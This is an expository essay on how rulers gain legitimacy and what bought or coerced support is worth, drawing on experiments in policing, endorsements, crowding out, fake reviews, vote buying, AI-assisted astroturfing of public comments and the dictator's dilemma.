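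An enforcer can also benefit from being elected. *Centralized sanctioning and legitimate authority promote cooperation in humans* (Baldassarri and Grossman, 2011) reports an experiment in which 1,543 Ugandan farmers from 50 producer cooperatives played a version of the public goods game. In this game, players receive some money and decide how much to put into a common pot, which the organiser usually doubles and divides among everyone (F1000, *Legitimate authority?*, 2011). The group earns most if everybody contributes, but each player earns most by contributing nothing. In the Ugandan version, one farmer acted as monitor and could punish the others. Some groups elected their monitor and others got one by lottery. The farmers contributed more under an elected monitor, though an election may also pick a more capable person, so acceptance may not account for the whole difference.

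People sometimes set up an enforcer voluntarily. In *Building the Leviathan* (Gross, Méder and colleagues, 2016), free-riding persisted when each player kept the power to punish. When players could transfer that power, those who cooperated but disliked punishing gave theirs to others willing to punish for the good of the group, and cooperation lasted.

Acceptance also brings a ruler help from bystanders. In a similar game in *Institutional Sources of Legitimate Authority* (Dickson, Gordon and Huber, 2015), an unelected authority picked one player to punish, and the other players could help or hinder it. The experimenters used these choices, rather than stated opinions, to measure legitimacy. They varied how they paid the authority and how much the players could see of its decisions. According to a summary by the teaching site PoliSciData, players who could see more gave more support to an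 authority on a fixed salary than to one that profited from the penalties. Support for every type of authority was lower when players could see less. Police who keep the fines they collect should therefore expect fewer witnesses to come forward.

Punishment can also reduce acceptance. *Moral Agreement With Punished Acts Decreases Perceptions of Punisher Legitimacy* reports an experiment in which more than 500 participants took part, and people thought an authority less legitimate when it punished something they saw little wrong with. A ruler who enforces an unpopular law may therefore make some willing subjects reluctant to obey, and would then have to pay for more inspectors.

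### Fair policing on real streets

In *Reforming the police through procedural justice training*, Weisburd, Telep and colleagues (2022) tested Tyler's theory outside the laboratory. They chose 120 high-crime residential street segments in Tucson, Houston and Cambridge, Massachusetts, and randomly assigned half of them to officers with 40 hours of training in procedural justice. The training taught officers to let people have their say, stay neutral, show respect and give people reason to trust their motives. Officers on the other streets had half a day's training in policing high-crime streets.

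Observers rode along on 129 shifts without knowing which officers had taken the long course. They saw the trained officers act more fairly and show much less disrespect. These officers made over 60 per cent fewer arrests, yet recorded crime on their streets was 14 per cent lower, relative to the other streets, during the nine-month trial. Residents of their streets were also less likely to say that the police harassed people or used too much force.

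Treatment improved and recorded crime fell, but residents' opinion of police legitimacy hardly changed. In Tyler's theory, better treatment reduces crime by improving that opinion. Weisburd and colleagues concluded that their results do not support the theory, but noted that officers without the training still did about 40 to 50 per cent of the policing on these streets, and that residents may have judged the police by them. The evidence that crime fell is also weaker than the evidence that conduct improved, because residents' calls about crime did not fall significantly and the gap in recorded crime was no longer significant after the trial ended.

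Other trials are more consistent with Tyler's view. *Procedural justice and forensic mental health* cites a review of 28 studies of police training. In eight evaluations, the odds that members of the public would comply and cooperate were 1.62 times as high with officers trained in such principles. The estimate for legitimacy was similar, at 1.58, but it came from seven evaluations and was too imprecise to rule out no effect. In a doctoral thesis drawing on a Scottish police trial and several online experiments, Posch concludes that fair conduct in an encounter affects how legitimate people find the police.

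Two findings therefore hold up fairly well against Nagin and Telep's criticism. People in small groups often cooperate more with a rule or an enforcer they have chosen, and people cooperate more with police officers who treat them considerately. Nobody has yet proved that a whole population obeys the law more *because* it regards its rulers as legitimate. The savings in the tax example could be real, but nobody knows how many of the willing households in a real country pay because they consider their rulers legitimate rather than from habit or private conscience.

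### Measuring legitimacy across countries

Researchers would have to measure legitimacy before they could settle the matter for whole countries, and the development economist Blattman complains that they have a poor idea of what it is or how to measure it. The political scientist Bruce Gilley made a well-known attempt in 2006, scoring 72 countries on legality, justification and consent, which are close to Beetham's three conditions. He relied mostly on surveys for the first two, and measured consent by behaviour such as voting and paying taxes that are fairly easy to evade.

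If a country's legitimacy score counts whether people pay tax, nobody can use the score to show that legitimacy makes them pay. Behaviour such as voting may also express something other than consent. The Soviet Union regularly reported turnouts above 99 per cent in elections with one candidate.

Surveys have a different weakness where people fear the government. Respondents cannot know who will see their answers, so it is safer to misstate their views, which is called preference falsification. Researchers try to avoid this with *list experiments*. They read half the respondents three harmless statements and the other half the same three plus "I support the government", and ask only how many statements each person agrees with. If the averages are 1.8 and 2.4, about 60 per cent support the government, although no individual has revealed their own view.

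Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick used this method in a study of China published in 2024. When asked directly, more than 90 per cent of respondents said they supported the Communist Party, but the lists implied that only 50 to 70 per cent did. Even that may be too high, because a frightened person might not trust the list either. In Russia in 2015, Timothy Frye and colleagues found a much smaller gap. Their lists implied that about 80 per cent supported Vladimir Putin, within ten points of the share who said so openly.

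Because the gap differs so much between countries, researchers cannot correct for fear by subtracting a fixed amount from every dictatorship's score. A cross-country table based on direct answers may well rank a country where people are afraid to complain above one where they complain all the time. People can also support a leader without thinking he has a right to rule, so a list experiment about support reveals little about whether they think he has that right.

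## Why can visible payment or pressure destroy the support it seeks?

Anyone who knows that some Chinese citizens only pretend to support the Communist Party will also discount sincere declarations of support, because they sound the same as false ones. Paying for praise has the same drawback as frightening people into it, because once the public knows that a ruler buys some of his support, the support he would have received without paying also looks bought.

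### The value of a bought endorsement

An endorsement persuades people because the endorser would probably have withheld it from someone undeserving. Suppose a man wants to be governor, and people think he is equally likely to be a good one or a bad one. Honest endorsers, such as newspaper editors or bishops, approve of a good candidate 80 per cent of the time and a bad one 20 per cent of the time, while bought endorsers always approve. The table shows what happens when 100 good candidates and 100 bad ones each approach one endorser.

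| Share of endorsers bought | Good candidates endorsed | Bad candidates endorsed | Chance that an endorsed candidate is good | Chance that a refused candidate is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 20 | 80% | 20% |
| Half | 90 | 60 | 60% | 20% |
| Nine in ten | 98 | 92 | 52% | 20% |

When nine in ten endorsers have sold their approval, an endorsement hardly changes the view of someone who started at even odds. A refusal is still as strong evidence as it would be if nobody had been paid, because only honest endorsers refuse.

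These figures assume that good and bad candidates buy endorsements equally often. If bad candidates do most of the buying, an endorsement can count against the candidate who gets it. In the extreme case, every bad candidate buys an endorsement and no good candidate does. Endorsements then go to 80 good candidates and all 100 bad ones, so the chance that an endorsed candidate is good drops to 44 per cent, which is lower than for a candidate about whom nothing is known.

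A rich candidate can make up for this by collecting more endorsements if each endorser decides separately whether to sell. When half of endorsements are bought, four of them persuade people slightly more than one would if all endorsers were honest. When nine in ten are bought, he needs 22 to do this.

But people may well suspect that a man who buys one bishop's endorsement buys them all. Suppose they think it equally likely that he has bought every endorser or none. One endorsement still raises their belief that he is good to 60 per cent, but ten out of ten raise it only to 53 per cent. Even a good candidate would win all ten honest endorsements only about one time in nine, so people will usually attribute unanimous support to payment. If eight endorse him and two refuse, people can be almost certain that he is good, because the refusals prove that he did not buy the endorsers. The Soviet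 Union's 99 per cent turnouts had the same weakness as unanimous endorsements.

### Why a legitimating agent must be able to refuse

The same reasoning applies to the churches and parliaments whose recognition helps a ruler. Greif and Rubin argue that a legitimating agent has to be fairly independent of the ruler, because praise from an agent he controls gives people no new information about whether he is fit to rule. They add that such an agent can still do the ruler a great deal of harm. If the agent condemns him, people take it seriously because the agent has much to lose by doing so.

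Suppose a court chaplain owes his house and income to the king, and would denounce only one good king in a thousand and one bad king in twenty. If people initially think the king is equally likely to be good or bad, the chaplain's praise raises their belief that he is good only to 51 per cent. A denunciation from the chaplain lowers it to 2 per cent, whereas a refusal from one of the honest endorsers in the table lowers it only to 20 per cent.

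The chaplain may still be useful because crowning the king in front of a large crowd makes the coronation common knowledge. That might be enough to win over the commander of the provincial fort, who only wants to be on the winning side, even if he has heard about the chaplain's house. A purchased ceremony can therefore coordinate people who don't care whether the ruler deserves his position, but it does little to persuade those who do.

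A ruler who wants recognition that persuades has to ask someone who could refuse, and whoever can refuse usually wants something in return. Independence is also a matter of degree. A newspaper that gets a tenth of its income from government advertising can probably still criticise a minister, and readers may trust it on most subjects but skip its editorials on the advertising budget.

### Crowding out

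In these calculations, payment changes only what other people can infer from an endorsement, but it may also change the endorser's own opinion. In 1970 the British social researcher Richard Titmuss claimed that paying for blood makes people less willing to donate it, because money undermines their sense of civic duty. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee (1997), in *The Cost of Price Incentives*, recount that the economists Robert Solow and Kenneth Arrow took up his claim but assumed that the two motives, duty and money, add up. On that assumption, if 100 people give blood for nothing and a fee attracts 40 more, a blood bank that pays should have 140 donors. If it has only 90, the fee has attracted 40 donors but driven away 50. *Crowding out* is this loss of willing cooperation when payment or control is introduced.

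Frey and Oberholzer-Gee tested the idea in Switzerland, where the authorities were looking for somewhere to put nuclear waste. They asked 305 residents of a possible site whether they would accept it, and 50.8 per cent said yes. When they asked the same residents whether they would accept it if the state paid each of them a yearly sum, only 24.6 per cent said yes. Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013), a blog post about the research, reports that acceptance also fell in a second survey of 206 residents, from 41.0 to 27.4 per cent. The offers went as high as $8,700 per person, but the amount made no difference.

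Strangely, a resident who would accept the waste for nothing may refuse it when offered money. One explanation is that the offer stops him from seeing acceptance as doing his share for the country. He would instead be selling his consent, which he may find distasteful. He may also take the offer as a warning, since governments don't usually pay people to live beside something harmless.

Simora found a similar reaction to power lines in a randomised experiment in Germany with about 10,000 observations. In *The effect of financial compensation on the acceptance of power lines*, people said whether they would accept a new line. Offering money to their community had no effect, but offering it to their household made them less willing. The companion paper, *Does financial compensation increase the acceptance of power lines?* (2017), gives two explanations: payment crowds out people's own motives,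 and it alerts them to possible harm.

The size of the payment might help to tell these explanations apart. In a model by the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole, people take a higher price as a sign that the thing on offer is worse, so a larger payment should worry them more. The economist Bolle contrasts this with a simpler account in which a higher price suggests a higher value, so a small payment could put people off and a large one should win them over. The Swiss residents reacted to being offered money but not to the amount, which fits neither account well. Their reaction is easier to explain if any payment at all turns a public duty into a sale.

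### When a requirement lowers effort

Pressure can have a similar effect. Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, paired participants as "principal" and "agent". The agent had 120 points and chose how many to give up, and the principal received two points for each one. Before the agent chose, the principal could impose a minimum. Most agents gave less if the principal imposed one. When the available minimum was 10 points, agents gave an average of 17.5 if it was imposed and 23.0 if they were left free. Most of those who gave less said they took the minimum as a sign of distrust.

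An example with invented numbers shows why more control did not always do more harm. Of ten agents, four are selfish and give nothing unless forced, and six are generous and give 30 points if left alone. Without control, the average is 18 points.

- With a minimum of 5, the selfish agents give 5. The generous ones take offence and give 12, so the average falls to 9.2.
- With a minimum of 20, everybody gives 20. The principal no longer has any goodwill, but he gets slightly more than he did by trusting people.

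A ruler with a weak police force may therefore lose more by giving orders than a ruler with a strong one, because he offends his willing subjects and gets little from the others.

Later experiments suggest the danger is smaller. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011), in *Hidden costs of control*, repeated the low- and medium-minimum versions four times, with 476 participants. They largely confirmed that control has hidden costs, but these were usually too small to seriously weaken the incentive. FORRT's *The Hidden Costs of Control*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the outcome as mixed.

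Ziegelmeyer and colleagues also gave their participants the original study's questionnaire, which asks how hard people would work in various imaginary jobs. The answers did resemble the original ones. To find out why, they repeated the game with 228 participants who received the same flat fee whatever anyone chose, and this time the hidden costs clearly outweighed the benefits of control. People seem to object to control more strongly when no real money depends on their choice.

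This is a problem for the research on nuclear waste and power lines, which asked residents how they would respond to a hypothetical payment. The Swiss figures may well exaggerate how many people would refuse real money.

Studies of actual behaviour have produced different results in different settings. Chao reported in 2017 that offering donors a thank-you gift could reduce charitable giving, and FORRT's *Demotivating incentives and motivation crowding out in charitable giving* records a successful replication from 2024. But Vorlaufer et al. (2023), in *Payments for ecosystem services did not crowd out pro-environmental behavior*, followed up a randomised trial that had paid land users in western Uganda to protect the environment. Six years after the last payment, the researchers let people choose between more and less environmentally friendly tree seedlings, and found no sign that the payments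 had made them care less about the environment.

How people regard the person in control also matters. Wendelin Schnedler and Radovan Vadovic found in *Legitimacy of Control* (2011) that the hidden costs of control disappeared when a requirement did not single out one agent. The Brown University students likewise cooperated more when a fine came from their own vote. So people resent pressure less if they think it is fair, and an accepted ruler can issue orders that would offend people if they came from a usurper.

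### States that nobody can reach by aiming at them

The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster proposed a more radical reason why attempts to win support fail. In *Sour Grapes* (1983) he described "states that are essentially by-products", which people can reach only while trying to do something else. An insomniac who concentrates on falling asleep keeps himself awake, and nobody can become spontaneous by following a plan. A man who tries to win admiration for his indifference to it has a similar problem, because by trying he loses the indifference that people would admire.

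If legitimacy were a state of this kind, nobody could deliberately produce it with money or force. But while an insomniac can't hide his effort to sleep from himself, a man who wants admiration only has to hide his effort from the public. He can give a fortune away anonymously and arrange for a friend to let the secret slip. If nobody suspects the arrangement, people will mistakenly admire him for not caring what they think.

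Legitimacy, like admiration and unlike sleep, consists of other people's beliefs. A ruler who wants it very much can still get it if his wanting it does not put people off, and often it doesn't. A candidate who spends a year asking for votes openly wants authority, but if he wins, his title is as good as anyone's because the law gives the office to the winner whatever his motives. Similarly, an heir may attend his coronation purely to secure the throne. On Hardin's account of trust, an obvious motive can even help, as when a shopkeeper wants my business.

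Elster's idea applies better to Weber's charismatic ruler, whose followers have faith in him as a person. In 44 BC, Mark Antony offered Julius Caesar a diadem, the headband of a king, before a crowd in the Roman Forum, and Caesar refused it. The refusal might have reassured people that he did not want to be king. But Cicero later asked where the diadem had come from and concluded that Antony must have brought it from home. Anyone who thought of this had reason to believe that Caesar's show of modesty was rehearsed.

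It also applies to institutions that make a ruler more acceptable only if they do real work. Elster discusses the French writer Alexis de Tocqueville, who thought jury service was an excellent education for jurors, though he was less sure it helped the litigants. Jurors get this education by trying to reach the right verdict. If the judge told them that the trial was an exercise for their improvement and that the verdict would be discarded, they would learn very little.

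A consultative assembly has the same difficulty. People may accept a king's decisions more readily if the assembly sometimes changes his mind. But if he sets it up only to gain that acceptance and ignores its advice, its members will be the first to notice. He can want the assembly to give him legitimacy, but he also has to let it influence his decisions.

### When payment works

Rulers can still have good reason to spend money on people. If a government builds a road across a farm and pays the farmer for the lost land, he may stop objecting. His change of mind is sincere, because the payment has made the bargain better for him. A bribe would pay him to say that the road is a good idea without changing the road.

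Free services can win support for the same reason. If a governor opens a hospital and the patients praise him, their praise is evidence that the hospital is good, even though it cost money, and that is relevant to whether he governs well. The praise would be weaker evidence if the hospital treated only people who praised him.

The research on waste sites is less encouraging than the farmer example. *Incentives and the Siting of Radioactive Waste Facilities* uses a 1980 survey of rural Wisconsin residents and reports what it calls limited evidence that incentives may increase local support and reduce opposition. *Public Attitudes Toward Siting a High‐Level Nuclear Waste Repository in Nevada* describes a survey of 1,001 Nevada residents about a planned repository at Yucca Mountain. Hypothetical rebates of $1,000, $3,000 or $5,000 a year for 20 years did not significantly reduce their opposition.

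This may be because the Nevada residents' willingness to accept the repository depended especially on how serious they thought the risk to future generations was, which depended partly on whether they trusted the Department of Energy to run the site safely. A rebate can compensate a homeowner for a fall in the price of his house, but it doesn't make the repository safer for his great-grandchildren, and if he distrusts the department, its offer of money gives him little reason to feel safer. People who already trust an authority may be much more willing to see its payments as fair compensation, so payments may work best for trusted rulers, who have the least need to buy support.

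### Buying a good name

A reputation is a belief about one particular person, but people often attach it to a name, and someone can sell a name. The economist Steven Tadelis modeled such sales in *What's in a Name?* (1999). In his model, some business owners are good and others are bad, but customers can't tell which is which and see only the record of the firm's name. When an owner retires, he can sell the name to a newcomer. Customers know such sales happen, but they don't see when a particular name changes hands.

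Suppose a city has 100 well-regarded restaurants. Good cooks who earned their reputations still run 70 of them. New owners have quietly bought the other 30, and half of those owners are bad cooks. A diner who picks a well-regarded restaurant therefore has an 85 per cent chance of a good cook, compared with, say, 50 per cent at a place with no record, so a good name is worth paying for. If every new owner had to put up a sign announcing the sale, diners would treat his restaurant like any other new one, and nobody would pay for the name.

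Good cooks could keep up the standard of a name they bought, but Tadelis showed that they can't remain the only buyers. If they were, diners would trust a bought name completely, which would make it very attractive to bad cooks. A good cook can earn a name by cooking well for a few years, but a bad cook can only get one by buying it. Some buyers will therefore always be bad cooks. They eventually ruin the names they buy, but they can charge good prices until diners find out.

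Rulers can also depend on a name that is valuable to them only while people think it is theirs. In 1605 a man claiming to be Dmitry, a son of Ivan the Terrible who had died as a child, took the Russian throne with help from people who believed him or found his claim convenient. He kept the throne for less than a year.

A well-known person's reputation is harder to sell discreetly than a newspaper or a charity, because most readers or donors don't know who the owner is. When Dmitry Muratov sold his Nobel medal, everyone could see that the buyer was someone else.

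### Who has to notice the payment

The endorsement calculation depends on how many endorsers people *think* a ruler has bought. If he has bought all of them and nobody suspects, an endorsement still raises belief from 50 to 80 per cent, for as long as the secret lasts. If he has bought none, but people assume that nine in ten are corrupt, it raises belief only to 52 per cent. In a country where bribery is common, an honest ruler can therefore suffer for other people's bribes unless people can tell that he is honest.

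The names Tadelis describes lose their value only when customers notice the sale. When the desired state is admiration or legitimacy, Elster's problem also depends on what others can see. Caesar's refusal could have worked if nobody had wondered about the diadem. Hiding the effort to sleep from others doesn't help an insomniac, but rulers seldom need to fool themselves to be obeyed.

Crowding out can happen even if the public never learns of the payment, because it depends on how the recipient sees it. A worker can't resent a hidden camera he doesn't know about, but someone who is bribed will almost certainly know it. A bishop might, for example, be willing to crown a king out of conviction, but secretly receive gold on the morning of the ceremony. The congregation is as impressed as it would have been without the payment, but the bishop may begin to think of coronations as something he sells,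 and the king's son may have to pay more for his own.

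## Do bought endorsements and fake grassroots campaigns work?

A bishop who secretly takes gold to crown a king is giving an undisclosed paid endorsement. An actress who appears in an advertisement for a watch is giving an open one. Viewers know that the maker has paid her and discount her praise, though they may still conclude that a firm that can afford her is serious. If she praises the watch in an interview without mentioning her fee, they will probably take it as her honest opinion.

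*Astroturfing*, named after a brand of artificial grass, is an organised campaign made to look like spontaneous support from ordinary people. Its organisers mainly want to make a view seem popular, whether or not it is right. A minister who receives 50,000 angry letters may drop a tax she still thinks sensible. Astroturfing therefore fakes what Hume called the presumed opinion of others.

### Bought reviews

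Online product reviews convey both beliefs, since the average rating suggests how good a product is and the number of reviews suggests how many people buy it. In *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2021), He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio studied about 1,500 Amazon products whose sellers were buying reviews. The sellers recruited customers in private Facebook groups and refunded the price to those who left five stars. Research assistants joined the groups and noted which products were being promoted, so the researchers could follow each product before, during and after its seller bought reviews.

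After sellers began buying reviews, the average weekly rating rose from 4.3 stars to a peak of 4.5, but fell back within two to four weeks. The number of new reviews roughly doubled, and sales rose from around 16 units a week to 20. After the buying stopped, sales fell and ratings dropped below where they had started, as more customers left one-star reviews. Among products that had been on sale for less than 60 days when the buying began, over a fifth of ratings were one-star two months after it ended.

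Many sellers also cut their prices and advertised more, so the rise in sales does not prove that the reviews caused it. But in March 2020 Amazon suddenly deleted a very large number of reviews. The sellers of 74 of the products had started buying reviews at about that time, so they got little benefit from them. In Amazon's sales ranking, where the best seller is number 1, these products' rank number rose by about 22 per cent after the buying began, meaning that they sold worse, while the other products' rank number fell by about 16 per cent. The fake reviews therefore do seem to have increased sales.

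Economists have shown that, in theory, sellers of good products might buy the most reviews, which would make the reviews work like honest advertising. Sherry He and colleagues give a reason to expect the opposite. Suppose two gadgets sell for $25 each, but the worse one costs $15 to make and the better one costs $20. A seller who refunds a reviewer loses the cost of making the gadget, plus taxes and fees. The seller of the worse gadget needs 2.4 extra sales to recover this, while the seller of the better one needs 8.1. The later one-star reviews also suggest that many of the products were poor, although some customers may have given one star to bring down a rating they thought was inflated.

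Amazon eventually deleted about 43 per cent of the reviews on these products. By then most sellers had already profited, because deleted reviews had stayed up for more than 100 days on average and the average buying campaign lasted 23 days. Hardly any of the sellers were well-known brands. An unknown seller can profit from a good reputation that lasts only a month, which would be too short for a ruler who hopes to govern the same people for twenty years.

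### Bought votes

An Amazon seller buying a review can check that it has appeared before he pays, but a politician who gives a voter cash cannot check how she votes if the ballot is secret, so she can take the money and vote for his opponent.

Field experiments suggest that vote buying often works. The economist Pedro Vicente studied the 2006 presidential election in São Tomé and Príncipe, an island state in the Gulf of Guinea, where a leaflet campaign against vote buying covered randomly chosen areas. Turnout fell in those areas and the incumbent did better, probably because cash had been bringing out voters for the challenger.

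Christopher Blattman and colleagues studied a much larger campaign before Uganda's 2016 elections, which reached about half a million voters. Politicians kept offering gifts as before, but votes moved from well-funded incumbents, who bought the most, to their poorer challengers. This was partly because the campaign persuaded some people to take the gifts and vote as they liked. The result implies that gifts had been winning votes, and that many voters had felt bound by them even though nobody could check how they voted.

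Handouts may win support for reasons other than gratitude. The political scientist Eric Kramon argued from research in Kenya that voters treat them as information about a candidate. In one of his experiments, people who heard that a politician had given out money at a rally became more favourable to him, even though they had received nothing themselves. Poor voters may reasonably think that a politician who hands out cash before an election is more likely to look after them afterwards. Openly giving out money can therefore win support where people regard generosity as part of a politician's job.

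A bought vote also counts as much as any other. The buyer can win office without anyone thinking he deserves it, although his claim to the office will be weaker if his opponents can prove he bought votes.

### Fake comments on net neutrality

A campaign of fake public comments can work only if officials take notice of the comments or can use them to defend a decision. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received more than 22 million public comments on repealing its "net neutrality" rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging companies for faster delivery. The New York Attorney General later found that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake (Arbel 2021, *New York Attorney General*, Associated Press).

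Broadband for America, an industry group whose members included AT&T and Comcast, spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million fake comments supporting repeal of the rules, at about 50 cents each. But a 19-year-old in California submitted more than 7.7 million fake comments opposing the repeal, and investigators could not trace the source of another 1.6 million that also opposed it. More fake comments therefore opposed the repeal than supported it, and counting comments would have revealed almost nothing about what Americans wanted.

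The FCC did repeal the rules, but this is weak evidence that the industry's money worked. The chairman, Ajit Pai, had proposed the repeal before most of the comments arrived, and the commissioners approved it three to two along party lines. According to internal documents Arbel describes, the campaign was meant to give Pai "volume and intellectual cover". Its organisers seem to have wanted to make a decision he already favoured look popular.

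### Comments in the age of AI

In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution in much of Southern California, considered fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. The board usually gets fewer than half a dozen comments on an item, but it received more than 20,000 emails against this plan, sent through CiviClick, a company that advertises AI help with writing to officials. The board rejected the plan seven to five.

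GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, which reprints a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that people inside the agency thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the board. The board had other reasons to vote no. The Trump-appointed US Attorney had threatened to sue, almost 40 local governments opposed the rules, and many of the roughly 250 people who joined the meeting complained about the cost. Janet Nguyen, who voted against the rules, also gave cost as her reason, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026). Two of the seven opponents would have had to change sides for the plan to pass, and nobody has shown that the emails decided two votes.

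The number of fake emails is also uncertain. The agency asked a small sample of the supposed senders whether they had written, and only five replied. Two said they had, and three said they knew nothing about the messages. Even if those five had been a random sample, the share of all supposed senders who would disown their emails could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. CiviClick's chief executive said that his firm had contacted more than half a million people, so some of the emails may have come from residents who agreed with them. It is also unclear what the AI did.

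The Los Angeles Times opinion article *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026) describes a campaign against clean-air rules in the San Francisco Bay Area in which ten residents disowned emails sent in their names. In North Carolina, officials checked messages supporting a gas pipeline and found that some of the supposed senders knew nothing about them.

The clearest evidence of how large fake campaigns can be comes from the British government's 2023 public consultation on restricting disposable vapes. Black (2026), in *How reliable is public consultation in the age of AI?*, quotes a newspaper report of a University of Edinburgh study of the 118,756 responses. The health department had identified 76 per cent of them as fraudulent, and almost all of those opposed the restrictions. Of the valid responses, 79.6 per cent supported the plans. If every fraudulent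 response opposed the plans, counting all the responses would have put support at about 19 per cent. The newspaper attributed the fakes to AI, although a much simpler program can answer multiple-choice questions.

This campaign failed. Officials removed the fakes before counting, and Britain banned the sale of disposable vapes in 2025. The 20,000 Californian emails were harder to dismiss because the agency could not tell how many came from real people.

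### Influencers and fake accounts

The AI industry has also paid for public support. Build American AI is an offshoot of Leading the Future, a super PAC (a body that can raise and spend unlimited sums on US elections). Axios reported in *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) that Build American AI would spend millions of dollars on advertising for federal rather than state regulation of AI. In May 2026 WIRED reported that the group had also used influencers on TikTok and Instagram. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, accused the group of failing to disclose the advertisements and of courting "left-of-center" influencers in a press release, *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026).

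Such influencers would be useful to the industry, as an independent bishop is to a king, because their support would seem freely given as long as their followers did not know about the fee.

Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* reports that Build American AI also called its mailing list grassroots, though it had built the list mostly through paid advertisements. The group had received $500,000 from Leading the Future, whose donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the AI firm Perplexity, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife. Transformer adds that Public First Action presents itself as fighting "Big Tech", though its only disclosed donor is the AI company Anthropic. No one seems to have measured whether any of this spending changed people's views on AI.

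In 2023 Gregory Eady and colleagues published a study of Russian accounts that posed as Americans on Twitter before the 2016 presidential election. They combined a survey of American users with data on what those users could have seen. One per cent of the users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure, and most of that one per cent were already strong Republicans. The researchers found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in users' attitudes or votes.

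AI makes such accounts cheaper to run but doesn't get them an audience. In 2024, OpenAI reported on five covert operations that had used its models and said none appeared to have gained much engagement or reach as a result. OpenAI had an interest in saying so. Language models have since improved a great deal, but even well-written posts can't persuade many people if nobody follows the account.

### What happens to trust after exposure

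Experimenters can invent a campaign, tell only some participants who sponsors it and compare the two groups' reactions. Michael Pfau and colleagues did something similar in 2007 with corporate campaigns run under misleading names. The messages moved opinion in the sponsor's favour while people did not know who was behind them. When the researchers revealed the sponsor, the gains disappeared and people thought worse of the company.

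Travis Ridout, Michael Franz and Erika Franklin Fowler reported in 2015 that a political advertisement from an unknown group persuaded people more than one from a candidate, but that information about the group's donors reduced this advantage. Viewers had probably trusted the unknown group more because they assumed it had no personal stake in the election.

The damage can also spread to groups that have done nothing wrong. In *Poisoning the Well* (2023), a study by the sociologists Edward Walker and Andrew Le, participants who were told that an outside organisation had secretly sponsored a local advocacy group became less trusting of advocacy groups in general. A residents' association that has never taken money from a developer may therefore lose support because another association secretly did.

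These experiments measure reactions soon after the news, and usually involve organisations that participants have no history with. They do not show how long the distrust lasts, or whether people would turn as readily against a group they had belonged to for years.

### Who pays when a campaign is exposed?

In the net neutrality case, the contractors were supposed to recruit real supporters with prizes such as gift cards, but nearly all of them invented the responses. In 2021 three of them agreed to pay more than $4.4 million, and Insurance Journal (2023) reports that three more later agreed to pay $615,000. These payments total more than the industry spent on its campaign, although the first three contractors had also supplied millions of fake comments and messages for other clients.

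The broadband companies paid no penalty. The Attorney General found no evidence that they had direct knowledge of the fraud, but criticised the organisers for ignoring warning signs and hiding the industry's role. The contractors had put millions of people's names to opinions those people might not hold. They had also cheated the companies by charging for supporters who did not exist.

A sponsor does not lose its reputation if nobody can identify it. Matt Klink, the consultant who ran the Southern California email campaign, did not answer questions about who had paid for it. The Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) reports that state legislators have asked for an investigation. The Sierra Club supported the defeated rules, so it has a reason to want people to think the opposition was fake.

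Public comment may suffer the most. If the air board starts ignoring mass emails, a gas company can still send a lobbyist to meet the board's members, but a tenant with asthma who can't get to a board meeting may have no other way to reach them. Exposing the campaign could then leave its sponsor with more relative influence than it had before. Officials would also have an excuse to dismiss sincere opposition as fake.

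Comments can lose value even when they are genuine. Planning Magazine mentions a British service that uses AI to let a resident object automatically to every housing project under review. The resident may sincerely oppose them all. But a planning officer used to know that someone who sent a letter cared enough to spend an evening on it, and she can't infer that from an automatic objection.

All this evidence has a selection problem, because researchers can study only the campaigns that somebody has uncovered. Farrell and Schneier, in *‘Grassroots’ Bot Campaigns are Coming*, argue that investigators detected the net neutrality fakes because they were relatively crude. More skilful campaigns may have worked better and gone undetected. But journalists are more likely to investigate when the side with the suspicious comments wins, so some campaigns probably stayed hidden because they achieved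 nothing.

The Amazon study has less of this problem, because the researchers watched sellers recruit reviewers instead of relying on Amazon to catch them. But they saw only sellers who recruited in groups the researchers could join. In politics, some of the boldest claims of success come from people who sell campaigns. For example, the claim that Klink's emails had left the air district's staff "reeling" appeared in a sponsored article.

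## What does ruling by repression cost the ruler?

A dictator who wonders whether his people like him has almost nobody to ask, because everyone in the country has a reason to fear him. In *The Dictator's Dilemma*, the economist Wintrobe (1998) illustrates this with the Roman emperor Nero, who was prouder of his lyre playing than of anything else he did. The Greek cities that held music contests began sending him all their prizes, and he decided that only the Greeks knew how to listen. Wintrobe uses the story to show that a ruler cannot find out by threats or payment whether people worship him sincerely or because he demands it.

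The more people fear a ruler, the less he can learn about how much support he has. This is called the *dictator's dilemma*. Wintrobe concluded from this that a dictator has more reason to be afraid as he grows more powerful. The dictator knows that some of the people cheering him want him dead, but not which ones or how many.

The standard illustration is the last speech of Nicolae Ceaușescu, the Communist ruler of Romania. In August 1968 he denounced the Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia from a balcony in Bucharest, and tens of thousands of Romanians cheered. In December 1989 he spoke above the same square to condemn unrest in the city of Timișoara, before a crowd that party officials had hastily assembled. This time people jeered. The film of the speech shows his shock, and within four days he and his wife were dead. *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues,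 2024) opens with this scene and remarks that he seems to have had no idea how unpopular he was. The cheers of 1968 may well have been sincere, but his officials could keep filling the square with people who knew when to clap, so he would have had trouble noticing when the cheers stopped being sincere.

### Loyalty and repression

In *How to understand, and deal with dictatorship* (2001), Wintrobe argues that repression alone is not enough for a dictator, and that successful dictators repress some groups and rule with the loyal support of others, such as business, organised labour or an ethnic group. A ruler's power therefore depends on both loyalty and repression. Loyalty is more or less fixed in the short run, so when something goes wrong, the ruler can quickly change only the level of repression.

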